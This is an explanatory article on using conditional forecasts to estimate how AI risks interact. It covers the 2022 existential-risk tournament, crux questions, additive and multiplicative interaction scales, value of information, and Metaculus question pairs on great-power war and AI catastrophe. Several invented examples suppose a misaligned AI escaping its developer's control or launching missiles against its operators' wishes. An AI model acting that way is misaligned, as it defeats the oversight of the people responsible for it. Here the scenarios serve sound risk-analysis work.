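# Using conditional forecasts to estimate how AI risks interact

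## Why forecasters are asked how AI risks combine

A conditional forecast is the probability someone assigns to one event, assuming that another happens. Since 2022, researchers have collected conditional forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), which can be used to estimate how the dangers of AI affect one another. An AI catastrophe could happen in several ways. A developer could lose control of a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers never intended. Terrorists could use a model to engineer a pathogen. Great powers could fight a war with AI weapons, or over who controls the technology, and such a war might make loss of control more likely if governments rushed untested systems into service.

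Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a great-power war before 2100 and a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe in the same period (both figures are invented). Those two numbers don't show whether the forecaster thinks war would make the catastrophe more likely, because they fit opposite opinions. The forecaster might think an AI catastrophe could happen only after such a war, in which case its probability given war is 25%. Or the forecaster might think war would wreck the chip factories and data centres that AI depends on, so that the probability of an AI catastrophe given war is zero.

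### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

The 20% and the 5% are marginal probabilities: each covers one event and ignores the other. A joint probability is the chance that two events both happen. A conditional probability is the chance of one event supposing that the other has happened, or that it has not. Here is the same forecaster again, now with a joint probability of 3% for war and catastrophe together:

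| | AI catastrophe | No AI catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **War** | 3% | 17% | 20% |
| **No war** | 2% | 78% | 80% |
| **Total** | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The totals are the marginal probabilities, and the four inner cells are the joint probabilities. Each conditional probability is calculated from a single row. Given war, the chance of catastrophe is 3 divided by 20, or 15%; without war, it is 2 divided by 80, or 2.5%. If the forecaster thought the two events were independent, the joint probability would be 20% of 5%, or 1%, and both conditional probabilities would be 5%. The next section uses the difference between the forecaster's joint probability of 3% and this 1% to measure interaction.

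None of this shows that one risk causes another. A forecaster who assumes that a war happens also assumes whatever probably led to it, such as an AI arms race, and the arms race could raise the risk of catastrophe whether or not a war followed.

In forecasting studies, the ultimate question, or U, is the distant outcome of main interest, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The condition is the event that the forecaster supposes will happen. Resolution means settling a question as yes, no or void under its written rules. For example, a question about catastrophe given war becomes void if no war occurs.

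### Why nobody can count the cases

A road-safety analyst can fill in such a table to find out whether rain makes crashes more likely, by counting wet and dry days with and without a crash. The first column is empty for AI catastrophes because none has happened.

The gap extends beyond AI. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024; first published in 2020) reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard that might end humanity or its civilisation. For a few hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, researchers can extrapolate from a record of past events. That record is biased, because it cannot include any event that would have prevented present observers from existing. For hazards with no precedent, researchers sometimes multiply together the probabilities of steps that do have precedents. Two groups of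 researchers used the same simple model to do this for a pandemic that starts with laboratory influenza research, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

In the review, 45% of the sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Probability in such work means a degree of belief rather than the frequency of an event in a series of trials. A person should be ready to defend that belief with reasons and revise it as evidence arrives.

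Beard and colleagues also point out that most studies examine threats one at a time, although global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to respond. A Bayesian network, a diagram that links events and attaches a table of conditional probabilities to each, can represent such combinations. The analyst has to find those probabilities, and where evidence is thin the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Modelling therefore still requires judgment about how the risks depend on one another, though it makes clear how many judgments are needed.

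### The tournament of 2022

The largest early attempt to collect judgments about these risks systematically was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers, from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The domain experts included AI researchers from universities and companies, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who work on extinction risks in general.

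Neither group is an obvious authority on what will happen by 2100. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years; in one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The experts were also not a neutral sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

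Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons as they argued in teams. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so for the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer, and they also paid for persuasive reasoning.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (July 2023) reports that, across all causes, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant, roughly, the death of a tenth of humanity. The groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

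In the tournament, forecasters who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. This correlation arises because some people are more pessimistic than others about all these risks. It is not evidence that anyone thinks a pandemic would make an AI catastrophe more likely, since a person can assign high marginal probabilities to both and regard them as unrelated.

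Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and feel freer to do so when any embarrassment they might face is far off. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short.

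### From a gap in numbers to conditional questions

The organisers had hoped that short-range questions would act as early warnings. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good proxies for long-run outcomes are elusive. The tournament supported this, as the two groups agreed on many short-range questions. Avital Morris, writing with the institute about its next steps, concluded that if worried and unworried people expect the same things by 2030, what happens by then will not show which of them is right about 2100.

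The superforecasters and experts had to disagree about how near-term developments would affect the long term, but the tournament's main rounds had not asked for forecasts of AI extinction conditional on such developments. A later survey partly did, by asking participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, exists by 2070. Under this supposition, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The comparison is rough because the unconditional question covered extinction caused by AI, while the conditional one covered extinction from any cause. Still, the experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the supposition and six times with it, so different views about when advanced AI will arrive do not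 seem to explain most of the gap.

A follow-up project in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, relied mainly on conditional questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it, and asked them to find cruxes, meaning nearer events whose outcome would change a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Conditional forecasts on these events can help show where a disagreement lies. Suppose two people disagree about how soon AI will write code to improve itself, but agree that this would put humanity in serious danger. Their forecasts of catastrophe should converge when both assume that it has happened. If the forecasts stay apart, the two people disagree about something else, perhaps how society would respond or how hard it is to kill everyone.

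The participants mostly continued to disagree. They forecast that one of the best cruxes they found would close about 5% of the gap between them when it resolves in 2030. That is disappointing if the aim was agreement, but it did rule out the near-term expectations the group tried as the main source of the dispute.

The project related each crux to the ultimate question separately, which limits what it can show about combined risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that the cruxes are presumably not independent, and that the researchers did not know how people would update if several came true together.

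### What a conditional question brings out

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, introduced paired conditional questions in February 2023 with an example from business. Two people may agree on how likely Microsoft's Bing is to gain a given share of the search market, and on how likely the value of Google's parent company is to fall, but disagree about how much the second depends on the first. Their answers to a pair of conditional questions would record this disagreement, which ordinary questions miss, so that other people could dispute the answers and eventually score them.

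*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), which draws on work with Rajashree Agrawal between 2023 and 2024, gives the fullest general argument. It starts from an old finding in forecasting research that skilled generalists often predict better than specialists who know far more. Molly attributes this to generalists being better at turning what they know into numbers. Farmers, for example, do not seem to beat traders at predicting crop futures. If so, much expert knowledge goes unused because experts lack a way to express it. This hardly matters on well-understood topics, where a number alone is enough. But with a new technology, experts disagree about the mechanisms themselves, and a slower method becomes worthwhile.

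The slower method goes like this. An expert starts with a rough 10% for U. The interviewer picks a related event, O, and asks how likely O is, how likely U would be if O happened, and how likely U would be if it did not. Say the answers are 25%, 25% and 9%. The marginal probability of U has to equal the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chances of O and of not-O:

0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 9% = 13%

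The expert now has a second figure for U and a reason for it. Repeating the exercise with other events, and then with the events that influence those, produces a map of what the expert thinks drives the outcome. Two people can then compare their maps to see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or which events belong on the map. The last kind of disagreement can be the deepest. For example, someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" may treat two crises as one question, while someone else sees them as unrelated. Molly therefore suggests that people forecast on each other's maps instead of all filling in the same one.

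This account is persuasive about why the questions are worth asking, but it gives less reason to believe the answers. The algebra doesn't show that 13% is more accurate than 10%. Molly treats a mismatch between the two as a sign that the expert learned something by thinking about O. That may be right, but careless answers also produce mismatches. The practical evidence comes from one conference session in 2023, where half the room wrote candidate cruxes and the other half judged them by forecasting. The session compared the quality of the questions but did not test whether anyone's forecast of U improved.

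### Stability and informativeness

The natural test of these forecasts is their accuracy, but most of the ultimate questions won't resolve until around 2100. Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show which side is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions resolved by 2025, with no link between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Two weaker tests are available now.

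The first is stability, meaning that a forecaster should give about the same answer when the question is repeated later or reworded without changing its meaning. But in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% under one format and 1 in 15 million under another, which asked for odds and offered different examples. Practised forecasters are probably less suggestible, but it is not known by how much. According to Morris, people also tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone makes them think about it, and then to overestimate its probability. This error is especially likely with questions about combined risks, because two rare events together are rarer than either alone, and the question draws attention to them.

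The second is informativeness. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls a question informative if knowing its answer would make a large difference, in expectation, to the forecast of U. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast but will almost certainly never happen therefore scores low. Suppose a worried forecaster puts U at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance. Their forecast of U would drop to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. By the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, learning the answer to that crux is worth between 5% and 10% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

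An estimate can pass one test and fail the other. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of AI catastrophe under every condition gives stable answers, but they imply that none of the listed conditions affects the risk. A forecaster who gives 40% if there is war and 4% if there is peace seems to expect war to raise the risk greatly, but that estimate is unreliable if the same person gives 10% and 9% a month later.

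## How an interaction is calculated from probabilities

The forecaster in the first table gave war and an AI catastrophe a joint probability of 3%, three times the 1% expected if the two were independent. The extra 2 percentage points measure how strongly the two events tend to occur together. When there are two dangerous events and an outcome, people use "interaction" to mean either that one event makes the other more likely, or that the two together are more dangerous than their separate effects suggest, even if neither makes the other more likely.

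An invented forecaster can illustrate both. Event A is a great-power war before 2050. Event B is the escape of a misaligned AI system from its developer's control before 2050. U is human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The forecaster gives U these probabilities:

| | No escape | Escape |
|---|---|---|
| **No war** | 1% | 4% |
| **War** | 3% | 10% |

### Dependence and interaction

Dependence between A and B is measured by comparing P(B given A) with P(B given not A), without using the probability of extinction. If the forecaster gives an escape (B) a 30% chance in a war (A) and a 10% chance otherwise, the events are dependent.

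Interaction concerns U, and calculating it takes all four probabilities in the table. War alone adds 2 points to the baseline of 1%, and an escape alone adds 3. If the effects simply added up, the risk with both would be 6%. The forecaster gives 10%, so the interaction term is 4 points:

10 − 3 − 4 + 1 = +4

This contrast combines four separate judgments, and therefore their errors too.

Both dependence and interaction can raise the total risk. Suppose that war has a 20% chance. The next table gives P(U) with and without each of them:

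| | Escape has a 10% chance either way | Escape has a 30% chance in war, 10% otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk with both events is 6% (no interaction)** | 1.70% | 1.82% |
| **Risk with both events is 10%** | 1.78% | 2.06% |

Interaction alone adds 0.08 points to the total and dependence alone adds 0.12. Together they add 0.36, because war then makes more likely the very event that is worst in wartime. In percentage points, the forecaster's total risk is:

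P(U) = 1 + 2 × P(A) + 3 × P(B) + 4 × P(A and B)

In the right-hand column, war makes escapes more common overall, which raises P(B) as well as P(A and B). But if a forecaster has already settled on a 10% overall chance of an escape and thinks the chance is 30% in war, the chance in peace must be 5%. P(B) then stays at 10% and only P(A and B) rises. Without an interaction, the total remains 1.70%, however dependent the two events are. With the interaction, dependence raises it from 1.78% to 1.94%. So the forecaster's choice of which numbers to hold fixed can determine whether dependence affects the total.

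A single pair of conditional forecasts mixes these effects, so two forecasters could report the same pair and disagree about the size of all three. In the bottom right cell of the table, the forecaster's P(U) is 5.1% if there is a war and 1.3% if there is not, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. War's own effect accounts for 2 of those points. The interaction accounts for another 1.2, because it adds 4 points in the 30% of wars that also involve an escape. The last 0.6 arises because war makes an escape 20 points more likely, and an escape raises P(U) by itself.

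### Four benchmarks for the same forecast

The figure of +4 depends on the choice to add the separate effects. Other reasonable ways to predict the risk with both events from the other three numbers give different answers.

One alternative treats war and escape as independent causes, each of which might lead to extinction without help from the other. Humanity then survives only if it survives each cause. Its chance of survival is 97% with war alone and 96% with an escape alone, and both figures already include the 99% chance of surviving everything else. Multiplying them counts that 99% twice, so one copy has to come out:

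1 − (0.97 × 0.96) ÷ 0.99 = 5.9%

According to *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations*, Bliss introduced the basic version of this rule in 1939 to predict how many animals would die after receiving two toxins that work by different mechanisms. The rule gives a slightly lower total than addition because some worlds would have ended from either cause, and addition counts those worlds twice. This overlap is tiny when the risks are small, but it grows quickly as they increase. For example, two drugs that each work in 25% of cases should together work in 50% by addition, but in just under 44% if they act independently.

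The multiplicative scale uses relative risks. Compared with the 1% baseline risk with neither event, war triples the risk and an escape quadruples it, so the two together should multiply it by 12, to 12%. The forecaster's 10% is lower, so the interaction is negative on this scale. McCaslin and colleagues instead divide by the forecaster's unconditional probability, which averages over worlds with and without each event. Multiplying relative risks calculated this way gives a predicted risk of 10.8% in this example, if war and escape are independent.

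The log-odds scale works the same way but uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Adding the logarithms of odds ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios. War multiplies the odds of extinction by 3.06, and an escape multiplies them by 4.13. Multiplying the baseline odds of 1 to 99 by both gives a risk of 11.3%.

| Benchmark | Predicted risk with both events | Sign of the interaction at 10% |
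|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 5.9% | Positive |
| Additive | 6% | Positive |
| Log-odds | 11.3% | Negative |
| Multiplicative | 12% | Negative |

The log-odds and multiplicative scales nearly agree when the outcome is rare, but not when a forecaster is very worried about AI and thinks the outcome is likely. Suppose a forecaster gives U a probability of 20% with neither event, 50% with war alone and 60% with an escape alone. Multiplying the relative risks gives a prediction of 150% with both events, which is impossible. The log-odds scale gives 86%, and its predictions can't exceed 100%.

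A claim that two risks "interact" means little without a scale. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out that if both factors affect the outcome, the absence of interaction on the additive scale guarantees an interaction on the multiplicative scale, and vice versa. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale therefore tells readers only that both factors matter. In their main example, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers with it, 0.95% for smokers without it and 4.5% for smokers with it. The additive interaction is about +3 percentage points, but on the multiplicative scale the joint effect is only 0.78 times what the separate effects predict.

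The exception is when an effect reverses direction between groups. In a breast-cancer trial that VanderWeele and Knol describe, most groups of patients did better on a treatment that included the drug tamoxifen, but women under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better on the treatment without it. This reversal appears on both the additive and ratio scales. A forecaster might similarly expect a ban on large AI training runs to lower the risk in peacetime but raise it in a war by driving the work into secret military projects.

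### What the benchmarks assume about mechanism

The independent-causes rule applies when either event alone can be enough to cause the catastrophe, while multiplication applies when the catastrophe needs two steps and each event affects a different one. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a disease with two stages, each with a 1% chance, so the baseline risk is 0.01%. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk is 0.02% with the first exposure, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both, exactly as multiplication predicts. The additive interaction is positive, at 0.04 percentage points, even though neither exposure changes the other's effect on its stage.

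So a positive additive interaction is weak evidence that one danger alters another, because it may only mean that both are needed for the outcome. The invented forecaster's 10% lies between the two patterns, closer to the two-step one.

A stricter test subtracts both single risks from the joint risk without adding the baseline back, which gives 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 percentage points. If the forecasts describe what the events would cause, not just what tends to accompany them, the forecaster must assign at least 3 points of probability to worlds where war and escape together would lead to extinction but neither alone would. This still doesn't show that war changes how an escape unfolds, because the two-stage disease passes the same test.

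Benchmarks can also mislead when the two conditions are more of the same thing. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes two hypothetical drugs with identical effects. A dose of 4 units of either works in 25% of cases, so on the additive benchmark, anything above 50% for the pair looks like synergy. But 8 units of either drug alone work in 91% of cases. A pair that worked in 60% of cases would look synergistic despite being much worse than a double dose of one drug. Similarly, a forecasting question about a first and a second AI escape could show an apparent interaction that is only the effect of a larger dose.

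### Which scale suits which decision

The additive scale is usually the right one for deciding where to spend a limited prevention budget. Preventing an escape lowers the forecaster's risk of extinction by 7 points if there is a war (from 10% to 3%) and by 3 points if there is not. Comparing relative risks would reverse the priority, because an escape multiplies the risk by 3.3 in war and by 4 in peace. Similarly, according to VanderWeele and Knol, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although the relative risk from asbestos is higher for non-smokers. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* also treats the additive scale as more relevant for disease prevention.

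Researchers don't always choose their scale with a decision in mind. In a review of 75 epidemiological studies that VanderWeele and Knol cite, 61% examined interaction or a related question, but only one study reported an additive measure. VanderWeele and Knol suspect this is because standard statistical software produces the multiplicative measure automatically, and they recommend reporting both measures.

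Ratios are more useful for comparing forecasters whose baseline risks are far apart. Suppose a sceptic and a worried forecaster both think that war triples the risk, an escape quadruples it and the two together multiply it by ten. The sceptic's baseline is 0.01% and the worried forecaster's is 5%. They agree about the relative effects, but their additive interactions are 0.04 and 20 percentage points because their baselines differ. A study that reports relative risks should also give the baseline, because a policymaker cannot tell from relative risks alone how much risk is at stake.

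The action being considered also affects how the probabilities must be interpreted. Deciding whether preventing an escape deserves more effort in wartime requires estimates of what an escape would cause in war and in peace. These estimates are enough even if war is only a sign of a more dangerous world. The argument that preventing war would make escapes less deadly also depends on war itself causing the difference. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a housing programme for homeless adults. If the programme works better for those with part-time jobs, that is a reason to offer it to them first. But finding jobs for the others might not make it work better for them, since employment may only be a sign of better mental health. Forecasters rarely have to say whether they are treating a condition such as war as a cause or only as a sign.

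### How many numbers a forecaster has to give

For two yes/no events, a forecaster has to estimate seven numbers: the risk under each of the four combinations of outcomes, and the probabilities of three of those combinations (the fourth follows because they sum to 100%). Each further event doubles the number of combinations. Four events therefore take 31 numbers (16 conditional risks and 15 probabilities), and ten events would take 2,047.

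Asking about four cruxes one at a time takes only nine numbers: P(U), the probability of each crux, and P(U) given each crux. The probability of U without each crux can be calculated from these. The other 22 numbers describe how the cruxes combine. Eleven describe dependence among the cruxes, in pairs, threes and all four together, and eleven describe interactions in their effect on U. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues warn that separate ratings of several conditions cannot show whether their combined value is additive, synergistic or antagonistic.

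People who build Bayesian networks have long faced this problem and often use a shortcut called noisy-OR, which applies the independent-causes rule to any number of causes. The expert gives one number for each cause and, usually, a base rate for everything else. Four cruxes then need five conditional risks instead of 16. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 1987) describes a model of root disorders in which an extended version of noisy-OR replaced 54 parameters with 10. The probabilities it generated were very similar to those an expert had assessed directly.

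That success doesn't carry over to a study of interactions, because noisy-OR would fill the last cell of the forecaster's table with 5.9% whatever the forecaster believed about war and escape together. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* objects to the independence assumption because causes seldom act independently in the networks it considers, though it agrees that experts are short of time and rarely want to work through long lists of distributions. A compromise is to ask about pairs of cruxes and assume no further interaction when three or four combine. For four cruxes, this takes 11 conditional risks. But "no further interaction" again has to be defined on some scale, and the choice of scale affects the estimate for every scenario that nobody was asked about.

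### The value of information

With so many possible questions, researchers need a way to decide which cruxes deserve the effort. McCaslin and colleagues score how informative a crux is by its value of information (VOI). They measure how far an answer moves the forecast of U by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes/no question, the divergence of a new probability q from an old probability p is:

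D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This has a concrete meaning. Suppose a forecaster earns the logarithm of whatever probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. D is how much more they expect to earn by reporting q instead of p, if q is what they now believe. The VOI of a crux C averages this gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

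No crux can be worth more than learning the answer to U itself. The value of that is the entropy of U, a measure of the forecaster's present uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Dividing VOI by H(U) expresses it as a percentage of its maximum. Without this step, confident forecasters would seem to find every question uninformative. McCaslin and colleagues point out that someone who puts U at one in a million can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to learning something that would raise that estimate to 0.1%. A higher chance would contradict the original estimate.

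Take the invented forecaster again, with a 20% chance of war, an independent 10% chance of an escape and a 10% risk when both occur. P(U) is 1.78%, rising to 3.7% if there is a war and falling to 1.3% if there is not. With natural logarithms, the divergences are 0.0081 and 0.0007:

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0081 + 0.8 × 0.0007 = 0.0022

H(U) is 0.0893, so learning whether a war happens scores about 2.5% of the maximum. A war would roughly double the forecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction, but nearly all of the uncertainty about extinction would remain whether or not it happened. Low scores like this are common in published work. The scores measure only how much a forecaster would learn, so a crux that nobody can influence may score as high as one that a government could act on.

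Inconsistent forecasts can raise the score that the formula gives a crux. In the earlier example, Molly's expert began with 10% for U and then gave conditional answers that implied 13%. The crux scores 4.9% of the maximum if the calculation uses 13%, and 7.2% if it uses the original 10%. The whole increase in VOI comes from the mismatch. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post on the same work, deliberately leaves such answers uncorrected. A high score is therefore more believable when the forecasts are coherent.

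VOI extends to several cruxes by averaging the divergence over all their scenarios. The result need not equal the sum of the separate scores, but for the invented forecaster it comes very close. War scores 2.5% of the maximum, an escape 2.9%, and the two together 5.4%. The additive interaction of 4 points barely separates the joint score from the sum, because VOI uses logarithms of ratios, and the forecaster's 10% is not far from the 12% that multiplying the two effects would give.

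If two cruxes are dependent, they can be worth much less together than the sum of their scores. Suppose each has a 20% chance of happening and they always happen together, and the probability of U is 10% if they happen and 1% if they don't. Each crux is worth 14% of the maximum, and so is the pair, because learning the second answer adds no information to the first. The joint value of independent cruxes is never below the sum of their scores.

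Two cruxes can be worth far more together than separately. Suppose two rival governments each have an independent 50% chance of building a decisive AI weapon. A forecaster thinks the danger lies in imbalance, and gives U a 10% chance if exactly one government succeeds and a 2% chance if both or neither do. Learning whether one particular government succeeds leaves the estimate at 6%, so each crux has a VOI of zero on its own. Learning about both has a VOI of 6.8% of the maximum. A researcher who ranked cruxes individually and kept only the best would discard both.

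## Question pairs such as "if war, then AI catastrophe"

The hypothetical forecaster needed seven judgments to describe two conditions and one outcome, which is more than most forecasting sites ask of their users. The usual shortcut is a conditional pair of questions, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is if great powers go to war and how likely it is if they don't.

### Building a pair

When Metaculus (2023) launched its version of the format, it called the condition the parent question and the event being forecast the child question. In its Bing example, the parent question was whether Bing would have at least 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child question was whether Alphabet, Google's owner, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Users put the chance of Alphabet falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores the forecast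 for whichever condition comes true and voids the other.

According to the Metaculus FAQ, both halves of a conditional pair must already exist on the site as ordinary yes/no questions. This lets anyone check the pair against the unconditional forecasts. But a pair often joins two questions whose writers never considered each other's deadlines or definitions.

Someone who could write both halves from scratch might build a pair on war and misalignment like this:

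1. Write the parent: "Will a war between at least two of the United States, China, Russia and India kill a million people before 1 January 2035?" Without named countries, a death toll and a deadline, forecasters would picture different wars.
2. Write the child: "Will an AI system acting against its developers' intentions kill at least a tenth of humanity between 1 January 2035 and 1 January 2050?"
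3. Check the order of events. Here the child's period opens when the parent's closes, so any war that counts comes before any catastrophe that counts.
4. Collect two answers, say 6% if there is a war and 3% if there is not.
5. Compare them with the unconditional forecasts. If war has a 20% chance, the two answers imply 3.6% for the catastrophe overall.

Because of the third step, the question pair excludes every catastrophe before 2035, including one that a war in 2030 causes within months. The child could instead cover the fifteen years after a war starts, but then its period would have no start date if there were no war. Shortening the parent's period to, say, a single year would exclude fewer catastrophes, but a war in that period would be so unlikely that the more interesting forecast, the one that assumes a war, would almost certainly be void.

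### Metaculus's format since 2023

Metaculus extended the format within months. By the end of March 2023, users could see how forecasts were spread under each condition, and in May Metaculus began allowing child questions whose answers were numbers or dates. Metaculus's *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament devoted to the format, ran from October 2023 to December 2024, with a new conditional question each week and about 60 planned.

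Metaculus later rewrote its site and cut or simplified some little-used features, but it kept conditional pairs, and the FAQ still explained them in November 2026. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, Sylvain Chevalier, who works at Metaculus, described them as a first step towards better tools, such as trees that link several conditions. Chevalier also wrote that the hard part of using simple conditionals for decisions is finding unconfounded ones, where no hidden factor drives both the condition and the outcome. It was still an open question whether such conditionals are flexible enough to be useful.

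A newer and looser feature is the question link, which Metaculus introduced as an experiment in August 2025 to let users record that one question bears on another. *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool* (Hickman, 2026), published in February 2026, describes a contest to find out whether the links help. Each participant who creates links gets a forecasting bot that relies on them. When the bot changes its forecast on one question, it takes the change into account in its forecasts on the questions downstream. The prizes depend on how well these bots do against a bot with no links. Unlike the 2023 conference session, the contest tests whether a map of connections makes forecasts more accurate, but only on short-range questions.

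### Existing estimates on war and AI

The most detailed estimate is not a pair on a forecasting site but a model that one researcher built. Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, put the chance of a serious direct war between great powers before 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of one deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. Clare then estimated several ways in which rivalry or war could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential:

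| Pathway | Clare's estimate |
|---|---|
| Tension makes countries cooperate less and race to build weapons | None: too uncertain to model |
| Nuclear war | About a 5% chance that a large exchange causes a severe nuclear winter |
| New weapons of mass destruction | Over 99% of the total modelled risk |
| The winner imposes its values on the world for ever | 1 in 10,000, given a war |
| A second disaster strikes a weakened civilisation | 1 in 10,000, given a war |

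All the pathways together came to between 1% and 2% by 2100. Since nearly all of that comes from new weapons, the result depends on how Clare treated them. The model has separate chains for worlds with and without a great-power war, which makes it the closest thing in print to a conditional pair on war and dangerous technology:

| Step | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents such weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
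| Someone deploys them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

In a rough calculation that uses 50% for the first step and the midpoint of every other range, the risk is 3.2% with a war and 0.7% without one. If war has a 35% chance, the overall risk is about 1.5%, inside Clare's range. But more than a quarter of that 1.5% comes from worlds where no war happens. War adds about 0.9 percentage points, so preventing it would not remove the whole 1.5%.

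Clare did not think the inputs were robust and expected further research to change some of them tenfold. Several academics who saw the model "kind of hated it", partly because it left out feedback, such as new technologies that raise or lower tension between countries. The model is also only loosely about AI, because the new weapons might be autonomous weapons or other military AI, but might equally be biological or directed-energy weapons. Clare left AI's share as an open question. The only pathway without an estimate is the one most relevant to misalignment, in which rivals rush development because they fear each other. Clare was unsure of the direction of its effect, because tension might also speed up defensive technology or lead countries to adopt more varied policies, which would not all fail at once.

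80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide for people choosing a career, has a similar gap. It puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. It warns that tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety to develop technology faster, but doesn't estimate how much this would raise the risk from AI.

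In 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated how likely each of 16 calamities was to directly kill more than a million people within a single year during the next ten years. They rated war the most likely, at 23% in the summary table and 25% in the detailed results. Their estimate for AI was 10%, but individual answers ranged from 1% to 40%, and one forecaster said their own estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%. These are marginal probabilities, so they don't show how the two risks are related.

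In their comments, one forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. They put the chance of war at about 60% if it arrives, reasoning that it would destabilise the world, and about 25% if it does not. The weighted average is 39%, close to the 40% that one forecaster entered for war. These estimates form a conditional pair, apparently a careful one, but AI is the condition and war is the outcome.

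A Metaculus series of questions about the world five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives also has AI as the condition. In October 2025, the 34 forecasters on *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) gave a 30% chance that it would no longer hold. The forecast on *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* (Metaculus) was 10% in November 2024, with 36 forecasters, and 8% in October 2025. Neither question has a companion about a world without AGI, so the 8% doesn't show whether forecasters think AGI makes a world war more likely. owencb (2024) argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that it does, because automated research would bring new military technologies so quickly that some of the conditions that now keep the peace would disappear.

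A small play-money market on the betting site Manifold, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, uses war as the condition instead. It stood at 18% in December 2025. Its creator wanted to know whether the damage to the world's chip supply would outweigh the boost from military research. Traders evidently expected that it would, and one commented that a war would be cataclysmic for the chip factories. The 18% is an estimate only of the chance that a war would bring advanced AI sooner, not of how much sooner or of whether an AI built during a war would be less safe.

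No public question pair seems to cover the probability of a misalignment catastrophe with and without a great-power war, though one could exist among the many questions that users have written. The published figures are mostly about how AI would affect the chance of war or how war would affect the speed of AI progress, and neither kind can substitute for the missing pair.

### Naming a single cause

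Both questions in such a pair have to define a cause of death, but a real catastrophe may have several. Suppose a government at war connects an unreliable AI system to its nuclear forces, and the system launches the missiles against its operators' wishes. Some forecasters might count a resulting extinction as "caused by AI", and others as caused by nuclear war. Their answers would then differ even if they agreed on how likely the scenario was.

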